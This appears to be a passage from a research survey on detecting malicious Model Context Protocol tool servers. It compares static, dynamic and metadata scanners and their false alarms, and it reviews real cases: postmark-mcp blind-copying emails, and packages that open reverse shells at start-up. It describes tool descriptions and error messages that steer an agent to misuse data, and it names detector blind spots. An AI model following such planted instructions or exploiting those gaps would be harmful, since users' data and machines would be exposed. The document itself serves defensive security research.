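| Others | 1.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some servers use several languages. TypeScript is JavaScript with added information about data types, and developers usually convert it to plain JavaScript before running it.

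A scanner that handles only Python misses more than half of these servers, while one that also handles TypeScript and JavaScript can parse at least part of nearly all of them. The language gap in the nine-server test is therefore large but fixable, and other static tools have already closed most of it.

Connor, the detector that compares a tool's behaviour with its declared purpose, extracts code slices from Python and JavaScript. Huang, Zhao and colleagues call these the two dominant languages for tool servers, presumably counting TypeScript as JavaScript. Many published packages include the JavaScript compiled from TypeScript, which Connor should be able to analyse.

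Connor needs a parser and a list of sensitive functions for each language it supports. It finds sensitive operations by comparing function names with the list, which has 286 entries for Python and 247 for JavaScript, including functions from popular libraries as well as built-in ones. Supporting Go would mean compiling a similar list and keeping it up to date, and would extend coverage to fewer than one server in a hundred.

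SCAN-MCP, which looks for dangerous combinations of tools, can parse ten programming languages. It uses Tree-sitter, a program that turns source code into a tree of its parts. A language model then describes every tool in the same format, so the later steps don't need a separate analysis for each programming language.

SCAN-MCP parses ten languages, but it may not work equally well in all of them. In the test on 100 servers, all 20 of its reports about combinations of tools came from Python or TypeScript servers. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other languages.

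### Code that a scanner can't connect to a tool

Even in a supported language, a scanner may be unable to tell which code runs when the model calls a tool, because developers can register tools in many ways. If a developer marks a function as a tool with a label directly above it, the scanner finds the tool's name and code together. Another developer might list the tools in a configuration file and write a central function that picks the code for each name. A third might generate the tools from a template when the server starts, so some names never appear in the source code.

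SCAN-MCP couldn't match 10.7% of the tools in the full collection to their code, often because it couldn't prove which tool the code belonged to. Missing source was probably not the main reason. Zha and colleagues searched the 100-server sample by hand and found source for all 754 tools. They later re-examined the code that SCAN-MCP had extracted from that sample, which covered 668 tools. The remaining 86, about 11%, are close to the failure rate in the full collection.

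Connor runs the server and has a simulated agent call its tools. The detector records the file, line and column of each function that a call triggers, so it doesn't have to infer which code belongs to a tool from the way the author organised the project. This works only if the server starts and the function runs.

Some source code contains too little information for any scanner to follow, such as when a program looks up its own functions by name while it runs, or generates new code and executes it. Zha and colleagues list both among the reasons SCAN-MCP may miss a tool's code.

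Python and JavaScript packages can include native extensions, which are written in a language such as C or Rust and compiled into machine code, usually for speed. A source-code scanner can detect the server's call to an extension but not what the extension does. If the validator passes the user's contacts to an extension, the scanner may be unable to determine whether the extension formats them or sends them somewhere. The extension's source may be available elsewhere, but the analyst also needs a scanner for that language and some assurance that the compiled version matches the source.

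Ordinary libraries can create a similar gap. SCAN-MCP follows calls through the project's own code but stops when a call enters an external library. It then judges what the call does from the library function's name and arguments. This is reasonable for a well-known library, whose functions do what their documentation says, but less safe for an obscure one that the server's author may also have written.

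A server can also arrive as a compiled program without source code. Source analysis is then impossible, and reverse-engineering the machine code is slow and requires specialist skills. A system-call monitor can observe the program as usual.

Connor benefits less from this advantage because it depends on code to understand what happens inside a tool. On real servers, some of its false alarms came from tools that ran compiled programs it couldn't inspect, so it couldn't check whether the tools' behaviour matched their purpose. If Connor had also recorded system calls, it might have avoided some of these false alarms.

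### Harm aimed at another operating system

Dynamic analysis also has compatibility limits. mcp-sec-audit's monitor works only on Linux, though Huang and colleagues suggest that later versions could use the monitoring systems built into macOS and Windows.

A run on Linux doesn't show how a server behaves on Windows. The malicious email validator might look for an address book where a Windows email program keeps it. That location doesn't exist in a Linux container, so the theft fails. If the validator checks the operating system first and doesn't attempt the theft, the record may show nothing unusual.

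Source analysis doesn't depend on the analyst's operating system. The code for Windows users is in the same files as the rest, and a data-flow analyser on any machine can trace data through it from the address book to the network, as long as its list of sensitive operations includes the Windows ones.

The obvious fix for dynamic analysis is to test the server on each system its users have. Malware analysts routinely run suspicious programs in Windows sandboxes, so the obstacle is mostly the extra work. Each added system means more runs and needs its own monitor and believable fake data.

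SandScope, the system that plants recognisable fake data in a server's environment, has a more portable option. Tan and colleagues enabled it to run tools in WebAssembly, a compiled format that works on many kinds of machine. The tool receives only the environment variables and folders that the analyst grants it, and its network access is restricted by default. SandScope can run a tool this way only if somebody has compiled the tool to WebAssembly or written an adapter for it.

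For other local servers, SandScope starts the original program and exchanges ordinary protocol messages with it. This works with servers written in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go, Rust and other languages. This approach has less built-in containment, so Tan and colleagues recommend adding an operating-system sandbox such as Docker.

### Most servers don't start on their own

A larger obstacle to dynamic analysis is getting servers to run. Many need something that doesn't come with the code, such as a database, another program or a key to an online account. Others were written for one developer's machine and refer to folders that exist nowhere else.

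Huang, Zhao and colleagues collected 13,526 valid servers from six marketplaces to test Connor. They kept only the Python and JavaScript servers that were self-contained and ran without configuration, which left 1,802, or about 13%. They chose this filter for practical reasons and could have set up some of the other servers by hand, so the 13% measures how many servers run without help.

The SandScope evaluation started with 100 repositories, 91 of which had an identifiable server to test. Of those 91, 19 failed to build, 31 failed at start-up, and six failed during calls or ran out of time. SandScope completed a short scan of the remaining 35 (38%). Start-up was the most common point of failure, possibly because many servers need accounts or settings that a test environment lacks.

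When a server wouldn't run, SandScope could sometimes get its tool list from the source code. Together with the lists from running servers, this gave Tan and colleagues metadata for 1,127 tools in 71 repositories, about twice as many repositories as they could scan by running the servers. Of those tools, 886 declared a security-sensitive capability, such as access to files or the network. Analysts can use declared capabilities to help decide which broken servers are worth repairing, though not to determine whether a tool steals anything.

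A server that starts may still fail when someone uses it. On some marketplace servers, a missing library or program made a tool fail, and Connor raised a false alarm when its simulated agent tried to download what was missing.

### How MCPZoo gets servers running

Researchers at Fudan University in China have tried to automate the repairs. Their collection, MCPZoo, takes its name from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps for researchers. Android apps come packaged and ready to install, but tool servers are software projects with varied and often conflicting requirements. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MCPZoo*, describe how they built the first version:

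1. **Collect the servers.** They gathered listings from eight directories and saved the metadata and source code of each server.
2. **Remove duplicates.** They standardised the web addresses, compared text from the servers' code and configuration files, and kept one server from each group of near-copies. This reduced 129,059 listings to 56,053 distinct servers.
3. **Build a container.** An AI agent examined each server's code and dependencies and wrote instructions for building a Docker image. If the build failed, the agent used the error log to revise the instructions, and it repeated this until the build worked or it reached a limit on attempts.
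4. **Check that the server works.** The researchers first checked that the container could run, then tried basic protocol requests such as asking for the tool list. They counted a server as runnable only if it passed both checks.

By late December 2025, 16,356 servers had passed. In the second step, more than half of the listings turned out to be duplicates, so directory totals can greatly overstate the number of distinct servers.

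In July 2026, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues) described a much larger version, in which a group of AI agents works out what environment a server needs and repeatedly diagnoses and repairs failures. The agents got more than 37,288 of 64,611 distinct servers running.

| Collection | Distinct servers considered | Servers that ran | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor's filter | 13,526 | 1,802 | 13% |
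| SandScope | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| MCPZoo, December 2025 | 56,053 | 16,356 | 29% |
| MCPZoo, July 2026 | 64,611 | 37,288 | 58% |

These shares aren't directly comparable, because Connor's filter excluded anything that needed configuration and SandScope's result includes test calls to the tools. Even the two versions of MCPZoo probably differ in more than their repair methods. The number of listings fell from 129,059 to 113,927 between versions while the number of distinct servers rose, so the researchers must have changed how they collected or counted servers. They may also have been partway through building the servers in December.

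Still, the July result greatly weakens an old objection to dynamic analysis, because it is now possible to run tens of thousands of servers with most of the work automated. Better AI agents will presumably repair more of the remaining 42%, but repairs can't provide the real accounts with outside companies that some of them need.

Without a real account, an analyst also can't fully test some of the servers that do run. A server for managing a company's customer records might start with a made-up password, return its tool list and pass a basic check. But every useful call would fail, so the code that handles real records would never run. The share of servers that an analyst can test thoroughly must therefore be lower than 58%, but nobody has measured by how much.

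Repair can also change the server being tested. An agent that writes only build instructions leaves the server's code alone, but it may install a different version of a library from the one users get. An agent that edits the server to fix a crash might remove the lines an analyst needs to see. Anyone using automated repair should record each change and compare the repaired server with the original.

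The build itself needs a sandbox, because installing a package can run its author's code. If an analyst builds the server on an ordinary machine and then moves it into a sandbox, malicious code may already have run on that machine.

### Which missing servers matter

Static analysis also misses some servers before their programming language becomes a problem. Zha and colleagues started with 17,972 records and excluded 3,699 (about 21%) because they had no working link or no verifiable way to start an MCP server. Many of these were probably dead or mislabelled projects that nobody could install.

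Many servers that won't run may also have few users, since people are unlikely to use an abandoned project that even a team of AI agents can't start. An attacker who wants victims has good reason to make a server easy to install. If coverage were weighted by each server's number of users, dynamic analysis would probably look better than it does in the table.

A test without accounts leaves out servers that need them, which is a more serious omission. A server with access to someone's email or company files offers an attacker far more than one that converts units. Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most valuable tools need credentials or special configuration, and that they could have missed malicious servers among the ones they excluded.

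This also limits the estimate that about 0.12% of servers are malicious, which comes only from servers that run without any set-up. The rate could be higher among servers that require a password, because they give attackers more to steal, or lower if attackers avoid anything that makes installation harder. Connor's results can't settle this because it didn't test these servers.

A directory that wants to check every new server can't create an account with every service, so it will have to rely on static analysis for many servers. A company that plans to install one server has to configure it anyway, so it can create a test account, fill it with fake data and run the server properly. The low average success rate of automated tests hardly matters in that case, because the company can set up the test itself.

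### Hosted servers

Everything so far assumes that the analyst can get a copy of the server. With a hosted server, the analyst receives only its messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that hosted servers are becoming more important as agents connect to people's online accounts.

A hosted email validator can't open the address book on the user's computer, so it can't carry out some of the worst attacks that local servers can. It receives the address that the model sends and can access any online account that the user has linked to it. But it could store every address it receives and sell the list, and neither source analysis nor a sandbox on the user's side would reveal this.

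The operator of a hosted server may publish its source code, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the server runs that code, so source analysis depends on trusting the operator. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that an honest operator may be running another version, may have wrapped the server in other software or may have changed its settings. A dishonest operator could publish harmless code and run something else.

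Metadata scanning works about as well on a remote server as on a local one. It is also the safest way to examine a remote server, because the analyst doesn't have to launch untrusted code.

Dynamic analysis can still test the messages and their effect on a model. An analyst can connect a sandboxed host to the server, give its agent fake files and an email tool, and watch whether the server's text leads the agent to misuse them. This could expose a description that tells the model to attach the user's contacts to each request, but not what the operator does with data the server legitimately needs.

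Connor's recall fell from 91% to 28% without the code summaries. An outside tester of a hosted server is in much the same position, because they can't see the server's code. The comparison is only rough, since many of the test servers attacked the user's own machine through tool code, which a hosted server can't do directly.

Planted data can sometimes reveal misuse later. The analyst could create a new email address, give it only to the hosted validator and watch the inbox. If advertising arrives, the operator has probably shared or leaked the address. An empty inbox is only weak evidence that the operator hasn't misused the address, and the test can take months.

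### A study of servers on the open internet

In July 2026, Padilla, an independent security researcher, tested hosted servers found through 11 sources, including MCP directories, code-sharing sites and search engines for internet-connected machines. Padilla sent a standard opening request to each possible address to check that an MCP server was there. In four rounds over nine days, Padilla confirmed 640 distinct servers and fully tested 414 of them.

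This is a small part of what exists. The internet-scanning company Censys found about 21,000 public MCP addresses in May 2026, according to Padilla. Most of the addresses in the search results did not lead to a usable server. In the last round, only 296 of about 4,110 candidates were working servers that the test could reach.

The testing program, Corvus, has 13 checks that examine only metadata and 21 that interact with the server. One interactive check looks for a rug pull. Corvus requests the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and then requests the list again. It raises an alert if the tools have changed and the server hasn't sent a notification. The check can catch a server that changes its tools during a session, but not one that waits a month.

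Padilla found and reported 68 vulnerabilities. Confirming them from outside the servers sometimes required indirect evidence. One document server took 11.9 seconds to respond when Padilla asked it to fetch an address inside its cloud provider's network, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the internal address. That is plausible, but a connection that hangs until it times out can cause a similar delay. A recorder on the server would have shown whether it reached the address.

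Padilla argues that source analysis alone wouldn't have found three of the flaws, including one in which a search tool passed the user's text directly into a database query. That seems wrong for at least the search tool, because tracing unchecked input into a database query is a standard use of data-flow analysis. An analyser given the code the server runs would have a good chance of finding the flaw. The advantage of testing from outside is that it works when the code isn't available or doesn't match what the operator runs.

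Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a common system for letting users log in and grant limited access. But he excluded servers that rejected the opening request because it lacked a login, so open servers are much more common in the sample than among hosted servers generally. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for all hosted servers.

That exclusion also limits what testers can learn about the servers that matter most to users. A server linked to somebody's email account should require a login, and a tester without an account can't get past it. Zhou and colleagues covered many more hosted servers, 7,973 by Padilla's count, but examined only their authentication and didn't call their tools.

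Hosted servers are also hard to keep track of. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Many were probably temporary test versions or programs on developers' own machines, and some may have come back later or begun blocking the scanner. A smaller share of the servers that Padilla had rated most dangerous were missing (nine of 41).

A test result for a hosted server can go out of date quickly. The address may disappear, or the operator may replace the program behind it without changing the address or the tool list. A user of a local server can refuse updates and keep the exact version that the analyst checked, but only the operator can decide which version a hosted server runs.

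A directory could give users some of this control by hosting servers itself. MCPZoo already builds servers from published code and lets approved researchers connect to them remotely. A directory that did the same for its users could examine the code, monitor the running server and prevent unreviewed changes. This would work for a self-contained server, such as an email validator, but would help much less with one that passes requests to a company's private systems, because the directory could see the data leave but not what happened to it next.

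## How far an alert can be trusted

A scanner that can examine a server may still misjudge it. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues, who built the larger version of MCPZoo, ran existing security scanners over their collection, and the scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers manually checked a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were correct.

The first figure alone makes an alert nearly useless as a sign of malice. If 0.12% of servers are malicious, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues found, and the scanners flag all of them, then an alert raises the chance that a server is malicious only from 0.120% to 0.124%.

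The second figure is a share of alerts, and one server can have several, so more than half of the flagged servers could have a real problem. If each alert had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, a server with five alerts would have a 97% chance of at least one real problem. Most of these problems would be risky capabilities or unintentional flaws.

Other scanners produce very different results for the same ecosystem. Schipper (2026) reports in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* that the scanner behind MCP Observatory, a registry Schipper built, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

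### Scanners that disagree

Chen and colleagues also found that the scanners clearly disagreed with one another. Two studies of agent skills (packaged instructions for agents) show how much scanners can disagree.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on about 67,000 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but 82% of those were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills either flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.082 for any pair.

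The scanners in *After the Party* (2026) were a language model, a static analyser and VirusTotal. They disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three covered.

Two scanners can disagree about a server and both be right if they check for different things. VirusTotal mainly looks for malware and a vulnerability scanner looks for mistakes, so a carelessly written but non-malicious program can correctly pass the first and fail the second. Schipper's argument that at most one scanner can be right therefore holds only when the scanners check for the same thing. This makes disagreement weaker evidence against the scanners than the manual checks are, but it does mean that two directories using different scanners could end up with almost entirely different lists of suspicious servers.

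Acting only when two scanners agree would shorten the list of alerts but miss many suspicious skills. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, SkillSpector was the only scanner to flag 56% of the skills that were finally judged "suspicious". A rule that required agreement would have missed all of those.

### From the laboratory to the marketplace

The best evidence on alerts for malice alone comes from Huang, Zhao and colleagues, who ran Connor and three other detectors on 1,672 marketplace servers. They had already tested all four on a laboratory set of 134 malicious and 130 benign servers.

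| Detector | Marketplace alerts | Correct alerts | Marketplace precision | Laboratory precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 9 | 2 | 22% | 98.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 165 | 2 | 1.2% | 81.8% |
| MCPScan | 577 | 2 | 0.3% | 75.0% |
| mcp-scan | 212 | 0 | 0% | 60.5% |

The main reason for the collapse is that malicious servers are so much rarer in the marketplace. This is easiest to see with odds. In the laboratory, the odds that a server was malicious were 134 to 130, or about even. In the marketplace they were 2 to 1,670, or 1 to 835, counting only the malicious servers that the team confirmed. An alert changes the odds like this:

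odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of honest servers that the detector flags. In the laboratory, AI-Infra-Guard had a recall of 91% and flagged about 21% of honest servers, so an alert multiplies the odds that a server is malicious by about 4.4. This brings the odds to 4.5 to 1 in the laboratory, a precision of 82%, but only to about 1 to 190 in the marketplace, a precision of 0.5%.

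Connor's alerts are much stronger evidence, because they multiply the odds that a server is malicious by about 59. In the laboratory the odds rise to 61 to 1, but in the marketplace they reach only 1 to 14, a precision of about 7%.

Both detectors were more precise in the marketplace than this calculation predicts, because they flagged a smaller share of benign servers there. AI-Infra-Guard's false alarm rate fell from 21% to 10%, and Connor's from 1.5% to 0.4%. Without this improvement, the rarity of malicious servers would have lowered their precision further.

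The change in false alarm rates is odd, though. Huang, Zhao and colleagues picked the 130 honest servers at random from the same pool as the other 1,672, so a detector should flag about the same share of each group. But mcp-scan flagged 39% of the honest servers in the laboratory and 13% in the marketplace, a gap far too large to be chance, while MCPScan's rate rose from 24% to 34%. Perhaps the team counted alerts differently in the two tests. The laboratory rates would still have been a poor guide to how many alerts a directory's reviewers would face.

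At this base rate, half of a detector's alerts will be correct only if an alert multiplies the odds that a server is malicious by 835. A detector with Connor's recall would meet that target if it flagged about one honest server in 900. Connor flagged one in 239, just under four times that rate, while AI-Infra-Guard flagged one in ten.

Detectors that read system calls can also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. King and colleagues also tested their trained detectors with the false alarm rate kept below 1%. XGBoost, which used metadata and the agent's transcript as well as system calls, still caught 86% of the attacks, and the small Llama model caught 82% from system calls alone. If 0.12% of the sessions were malicious, about one alert in ten would be correct at a 1% false alarm rate.

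Qwen3-80B, a larger language model that the researchers prompted but didn't train, couldn't meet such a strict limit. It gave many sessions the same confidence score, so no threshold could separate them, and its recall fell from 73% to under 1%.

These rates are per session. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate that watches 50 sessions a day will raise a false alarm about once every two days, even on a machine with no malicious servers.

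A detector can have high precision on real servers if it looks for something common. Zha and colleagues confirmed 83% of SCAN-MCP's findings, but SCAN-MCP looks for vulnerabilities, which were common in the servers they tested. They confirmed 124 vulnerabilities in just 100 servers.

### The same two malicious servers

AI-Infra-Guard and MCPScan, which analyze code without running it, found the same two malicious servers as Connor, so running the servers did not increase the number of confirmed detections. mcp-scan, which checks metadata, found neither.

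Connor's advantage was that it gave reviewers less work. AI-Infra-Guard raised 18 times as many alerts as Connor, and MCPScan raised 64 times as many. If a reviewer needs half an hour per alert, Connor's alerts take four and a half hours, AI-Infra-Guard's take 83 hours, and MCPScan's take 289 hours, or about seven working weeks. A directory with one part-time reviewer could use Connor but would soon start ignoring MCPScan's alerts.

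The comparison may be biased in Connor's favor, however. In describing the run, Huang, Zhao and colleagues mention manual checks only for the servers Connor flagged. If nobody checked the other detectors' alerts, their "false positives" are unconfirmed alerts. A malicious server that AI-Infra-Guard caught and Connor missed would then count as a false positive for AI-Infra-Guard.

There is also no sign that anyone checked the servers that none of the four detectors flagged. At least 713 servers went unflagged, even if the alerts overlapped as little as possible. Nobody knows how many malicious servers all four detectors missed, so their recall on real servers is unknown.

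Measuring the share of unflagged servers that are malicious would take a great deal of work. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen unflagged servers and find nothing malicious, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.12%, they would have to read about 2,500 servers without finding a malicious one, which is more servers than the whole collection contains.

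Checking unflagged code is more practical when the target is ordinary flaws. *Same Name, Different Server*, the census of the official MCP registry, includes a manual check of 120 files in which its scanner had found nothing. Two of them had real problems. That is only 1.7%, but the scanner covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, it missed problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. (Two cases are very few to go on, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,500.)

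### A sweep with language models

Asking a second model to check the first one's alerts is an obvious way to cut down the manual work. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe how the security company Trend Micro tried this on more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers:

1. An agent based on Google's Gemini read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities.
2. The same model, with a new prompt that told it to remove hallucinations and unproven cases, kept just over 15,000.
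3. The researchers took a random sample of 2,287 and gave it to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
4. The researchers reviewed all 438 manually and confirmed 93.

About 4% of the sampled findings were both kept by the Claude agent and confirmed by a person. Even among findings that passed every automatic check, only 21% were real. The Gemini model removed about 15% of its own findings, while the Claude agent removed 81% of the ones it checked. This suggests that a different model checks findings better than the model that produced them, though the Claude agent's instructions may also have been stricter.

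In 56% of the 438 findings, the agent ignored the context of the code. In some, it reported that an attacker could write to a database, although the server already let its users do so. In others, only someone with direct access to the server could exploit the flaw, and that person could do worse things anyway. Another 17% were about missing logins, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore. Another 5% were real flaws that an attacker was very unlikely to exploit.

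Oliveira and Fiser warn that a flaw in a local server becomes much more serious if an attacker gains control of the connection to the language model. Some of the findings they rejected could therefore matter to a user whose set-up differs from the one they assumed.

Their overall estimate of about 770 vulnerable repositories mistakenly applies the 4.1%, which is a share of findings, to 19,000 repositories. Applying the percentage to the 15,000 findings from the second step gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The 93 confirmed vulnerabilities were in 68 repositories, so the number of vulnerable repositories is probably lower still.

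The count could also be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent discarded. In the worst case that Oliveira and Fiser consider, the agent discarded two in five of the real vulnerabilities, and the total would be about 1,000.

The sweep looked for vulnerabilities, so its results don't show how well the agents would recognise malicious servers. Newer models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But malicious servers are much rarer than vulnerable ones, so an agent looking for them would need a far lower false alarm rate to reach even the same 21%.

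### Where static false alarms come from

Static scanners often have to guess at facts that lie outside the code they match. *Same Name, Different Server* shows how much this depends on what the scanner is looking for. Its author checked 42 of the scanner's findings in each of seven classes:

| What the scanner reported | Correct findings (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 39 |
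| Caller's login token passed on to another service | 33 |
| Network access without a login | 30 |
| Unchecked fetching of web addresses | 30 |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 16 |
| Broader access than the server needs | 10 |
| Input that can inject commands | 7 |

Alerts about dependencies were nearly always right, because a single line shows whether a dependency has a fixed version. Alerts about command injection were wrong five times in six, because pattern rules don't follow the other code that determines whether text can reach a command line. A scanner that adds both kinds of alert into one score hides this difference from its users.

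The study corrects its totals by multiplying the share of servers with a finding in each class by the measured precision for that class. This reduces the share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false positives, so the precision figures may be slightly low.

One noisy rule can also produce most of a scanner's findings. Schipper reports that 24,373 of the 45,525 safety findings MCP Observatory had in September 2026 came from a single code pattern of the lowest severity.

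Tracing the data properly would remove many of these errors, but it wouldn't stop a scanner from treating a capability as evidence of bad intent. This is the most common mistake in judging malice, and it accounts for many of the false alarms in Cankurt's audit. To avoid it, a scanner has to consider the tool's purpose.

### Where dynamic false alarms come from

A sandbox run can show whether something happened, but not always whether the server or the agent caused it. Some of Connor's seven false alarms in the marketplace arose because the simulated agent improvised after a tool failed, as it had in the laboratory test. Huang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a tool that previews code changes without modifying any files. The test environment had no code to preview, so the agent created some test files. Creating files contradicted the tool's stated purpose, so Connor flagged the server,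 even though the agent had acted on its own initiative.

An analyst could avoid many of these alarms by recording whether the server or a built-in tool performed each action, and by repeating failed calls with the missing files or programs in place. Ignoring whatever an agent does after a failure would be dangerous, because a malicious server's error message can contain instructions to the model, and the analyst then needs to see what the agent does next.

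Connor's other false alarms came from tools that run compiled programs Connor can't inspect, or that have no clear limits on what they do. If a tool is meant to run any code the user gives it, almost any behaviour fits its purpose, so a judge has no firm standard for calling something a deviation.

System-call monitors can raise false alarms because agents routinely do things that would be suspicious on an ordinary server. When King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, the Linux security monitor, the rule about starting a shell fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones, so its alerts don't help distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones.

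A few of Falco's rules were more informative. The rule for connections to unusual network ports fired in 4.6% of harmless sessions and 13.4% of malicious ones, so an alert roughly triples the odds that a session is malicious. That is far too weak to justify blocking a server, but it could be useful alongside other evidence. An analyst can also switch off the shell rule for agents, but no simple setting makes a static scanner account for a tool's purpose.

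### Nothing found or never examined

Malicious servers are so rare that a scanner that passed every server would be correct about 99.9% of the time. The accuracy of clean results is therefore almost meaningless, and a more useful measure is how much a clean result lowers the odds that a server is malicious.

A clean result multiplies the odds that a server is malicious by the share of malicious servers the detector misses, divided by the share of honest servers it passes. If Connor's laboratory recall holds for real attacks, a clean result from Connor lowers the odds from 1:835 to about 1:9,300. mcp-scan caught only four of the 120 malicious servers made by Zhao and colleagues, so a clean result from it lowers the odds by at most 3% on servers like those.

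All of this assumes that the detector examined the server. Schipper reports never having seen a dashboard that distinguishes a server where the scanner found nothing from one it never scanned. On 6 September 2026, MCP Observatory had not read the source code of 7,889 of the 74,101 servers it listed, or about 11%.

Schipper's registry shows "insufficient evidence" in place of a reassuring grade when a server's code hasn't been read. This label applied to 1,944 servers. Another 101 servers had a worrying grade although their code hadn't been read. Schipper treats those grades as a minimum level of concern, because reading the code could only reveal further problems.

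The registry's permission data shows that the absence of a flag can be misleading. The registry had captured the tools of 33,222 servers, and its keyword detector raised no permission flag on 27,352 of them. It had no captured tools for the other 40,879 servers. A dashboard that showed only "no permission flags" would be correct for 68,231 servers, but the detector had nothing to examine for three in five of them. For the remaining 27,352, the label would mean only that the keyword search found no matches.

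Treating unexamined servers as clean also distorts statistics. *Same Name, Different Server* covers 21,643 servers but has code for only 14,353, and 11.1% of those had a high-severity finding before any correction. Counting the other 7,290 as clean would have lowered this rate to 7.4%. The study instead leaves them out of its percentages.

A scanner may also examine only part of a server. That census fetched at most 40 files from each repository, prioritizing those most likely to matter, so a clean result for a large project doesn't cover all of its code.

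Scan results also go out of date. MCP Observatory classed 43,583 of its grades as current and 20,417 as stale, with another 8,010 waiting for its analyser. The servers it tracks had an average of 3,657 releases a day in the month before Schipper's count. A clean result should therefore include the version scanned, or users may assume it covers code written later.

In dynamic analysis, a failed test can look like a clean result. If a malicious email validator crashes before it opens the user's address book, the log will show no theft. If it starts but rejects every test address, the log may look even more convincing, because it shows a working server that did nothing wrong. A useful report lists which tools the analyst called, which calls succeeded and which parts of the code ran. It should mark any tool that never completed a call as "not tested".

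## Known malicious servers and what each method would have seen

Security companies and researchers have documented malicious tool servers since September 2025. Only two, mcp-pdftool-plus and mcp-server-todo, have published results from several detectors. For the rest, the people who found them describe how the attack worked, and readers have to infer what each method would have shown.

### postmark-mcp and the update that stole emails

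Postmark, a service that companies use to send emails from their software, maintains an official tool server on GitHub. In September 2025, someone copied that server's code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email an agent sent through the server to the package's developer.

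Koi's risk engine flagged a change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers then found the line in the code. Koi doesn't say whether the engine runs packages or only reads them, so the discovery isn't evidence for one method over the other.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the server, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. It also warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. This server hadn't been public long enough for that. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was uploaded on September 15 and downloaded 1,643 times in total, in an article from the same month, so it had been public for about two weeks at most. Users probably trusted the familiar name more than the package's record.

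A metadata scan would almost certainly have found nothing. Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so the tool descriptions, and any hashes of them, should have stayed the same. The agent also had no sign of a problem, because each call sent the email and reported success.

The theft is easy to recognise in the source code, which contains the extra recipient's address in plain text. Automated data-flow analysis would have had more trouble, because a legitimate email tool also passes message text to Postmark, and the malicious version only adds a recipient. A scanner would need to compare the code with its description, as DCIChecker does, or with an earlier version. Comparing versions would leave a reviewer a single unexplained line to read.

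System-call records would probably have helped little. Unlike the malicious email validator, which has to open an address book, postmark-mcp already had the data it stole. Postmark delivered the blind copies, so the server would have contacted the same machine in both versions, over an encrypted connection. A sandbox run could have exposed the theft on the first call if the analyst recorded the request before encryption or sent it to a fake Postmark service. A test account would also have worked, since the copies should appear in its email logs, where Koi advises victims to look for them.

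This rug pull shows that a scan covers only one version at one time. Even an accurate scan of version 1.0.15 would not have revealed the malicious code in version 1.0.16. Anyone whose configuration fetched the newest version at each launch could have switched to the malicious version by restarting the host. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept running.

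### Back doors that open before the server starts

Five days after its first report, Koi described a second malicious server, @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server, which offered a working tool for running commands on the user's machine. The version published on September 6 was harmless. An update on September 30 added two reverse shells, which connect the victim's machine to an attacker who can then run commands on it. One opened when the user installed the package and the other when the server started. The server had hundreds of installs by the time Koi found it while scanning marketplaces.

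JFrog, a company that checks software packages, then found three Python servers from the same campaign. Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, lists them as mcp-runcmd-server, mcp-runcommand-server and mcp-runcommand-server2, with about 1,600 downloads in total. All three opened a reverse shell to the same attacker's machine before starting the MCP server. JFrog published its report on October 19, nine days after OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, recorded mcp-runcommand-server in *MAL-2025-191647* (2025).

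The author disclosed some of this in the README, writing in Chinese that the server could run commands and would automatically connect to a specified address at start-up. Korolevski suggests that the author may have been trying to hide malicious intent by declaring the connection openly. A detector that judged behaviour against the README might well let the server pass. But the README didn't mention that the connection gave somebody else control of the machine, and a reader could easily assume that the user would choose the address.

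A metadata scanner would probably have flagged the command-running tool as a risky capability, as it would in a similar honest server. A scanner that launches servers to get their tool lists would have opened the reverse shell before reading any descriptions.

The harm is plain in the source code, and Korolevski's report shows the lines responsible. But some of the more sophisticated scanners would probably miss them. MCPInspect keeps only alerts inside tool code, and SCAN-MCP starts its analysis from the tools. Focusing on tools makes sense for finding vulnerabilities, because an outside attacker usually has to go through one. But a malicious author can put the attack in the start-up routine, which runs without a tool call.

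Connor may have the same gap. It checks the launch command, which here could just name a package, and then examines the code that tool calls trigger. None of the 19 attack routes that Huang, Zhao and colleagues used to build their test servers involves hiding code in the server's start-up routine. Connor's high recall in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to whether it would have detected this campaign.

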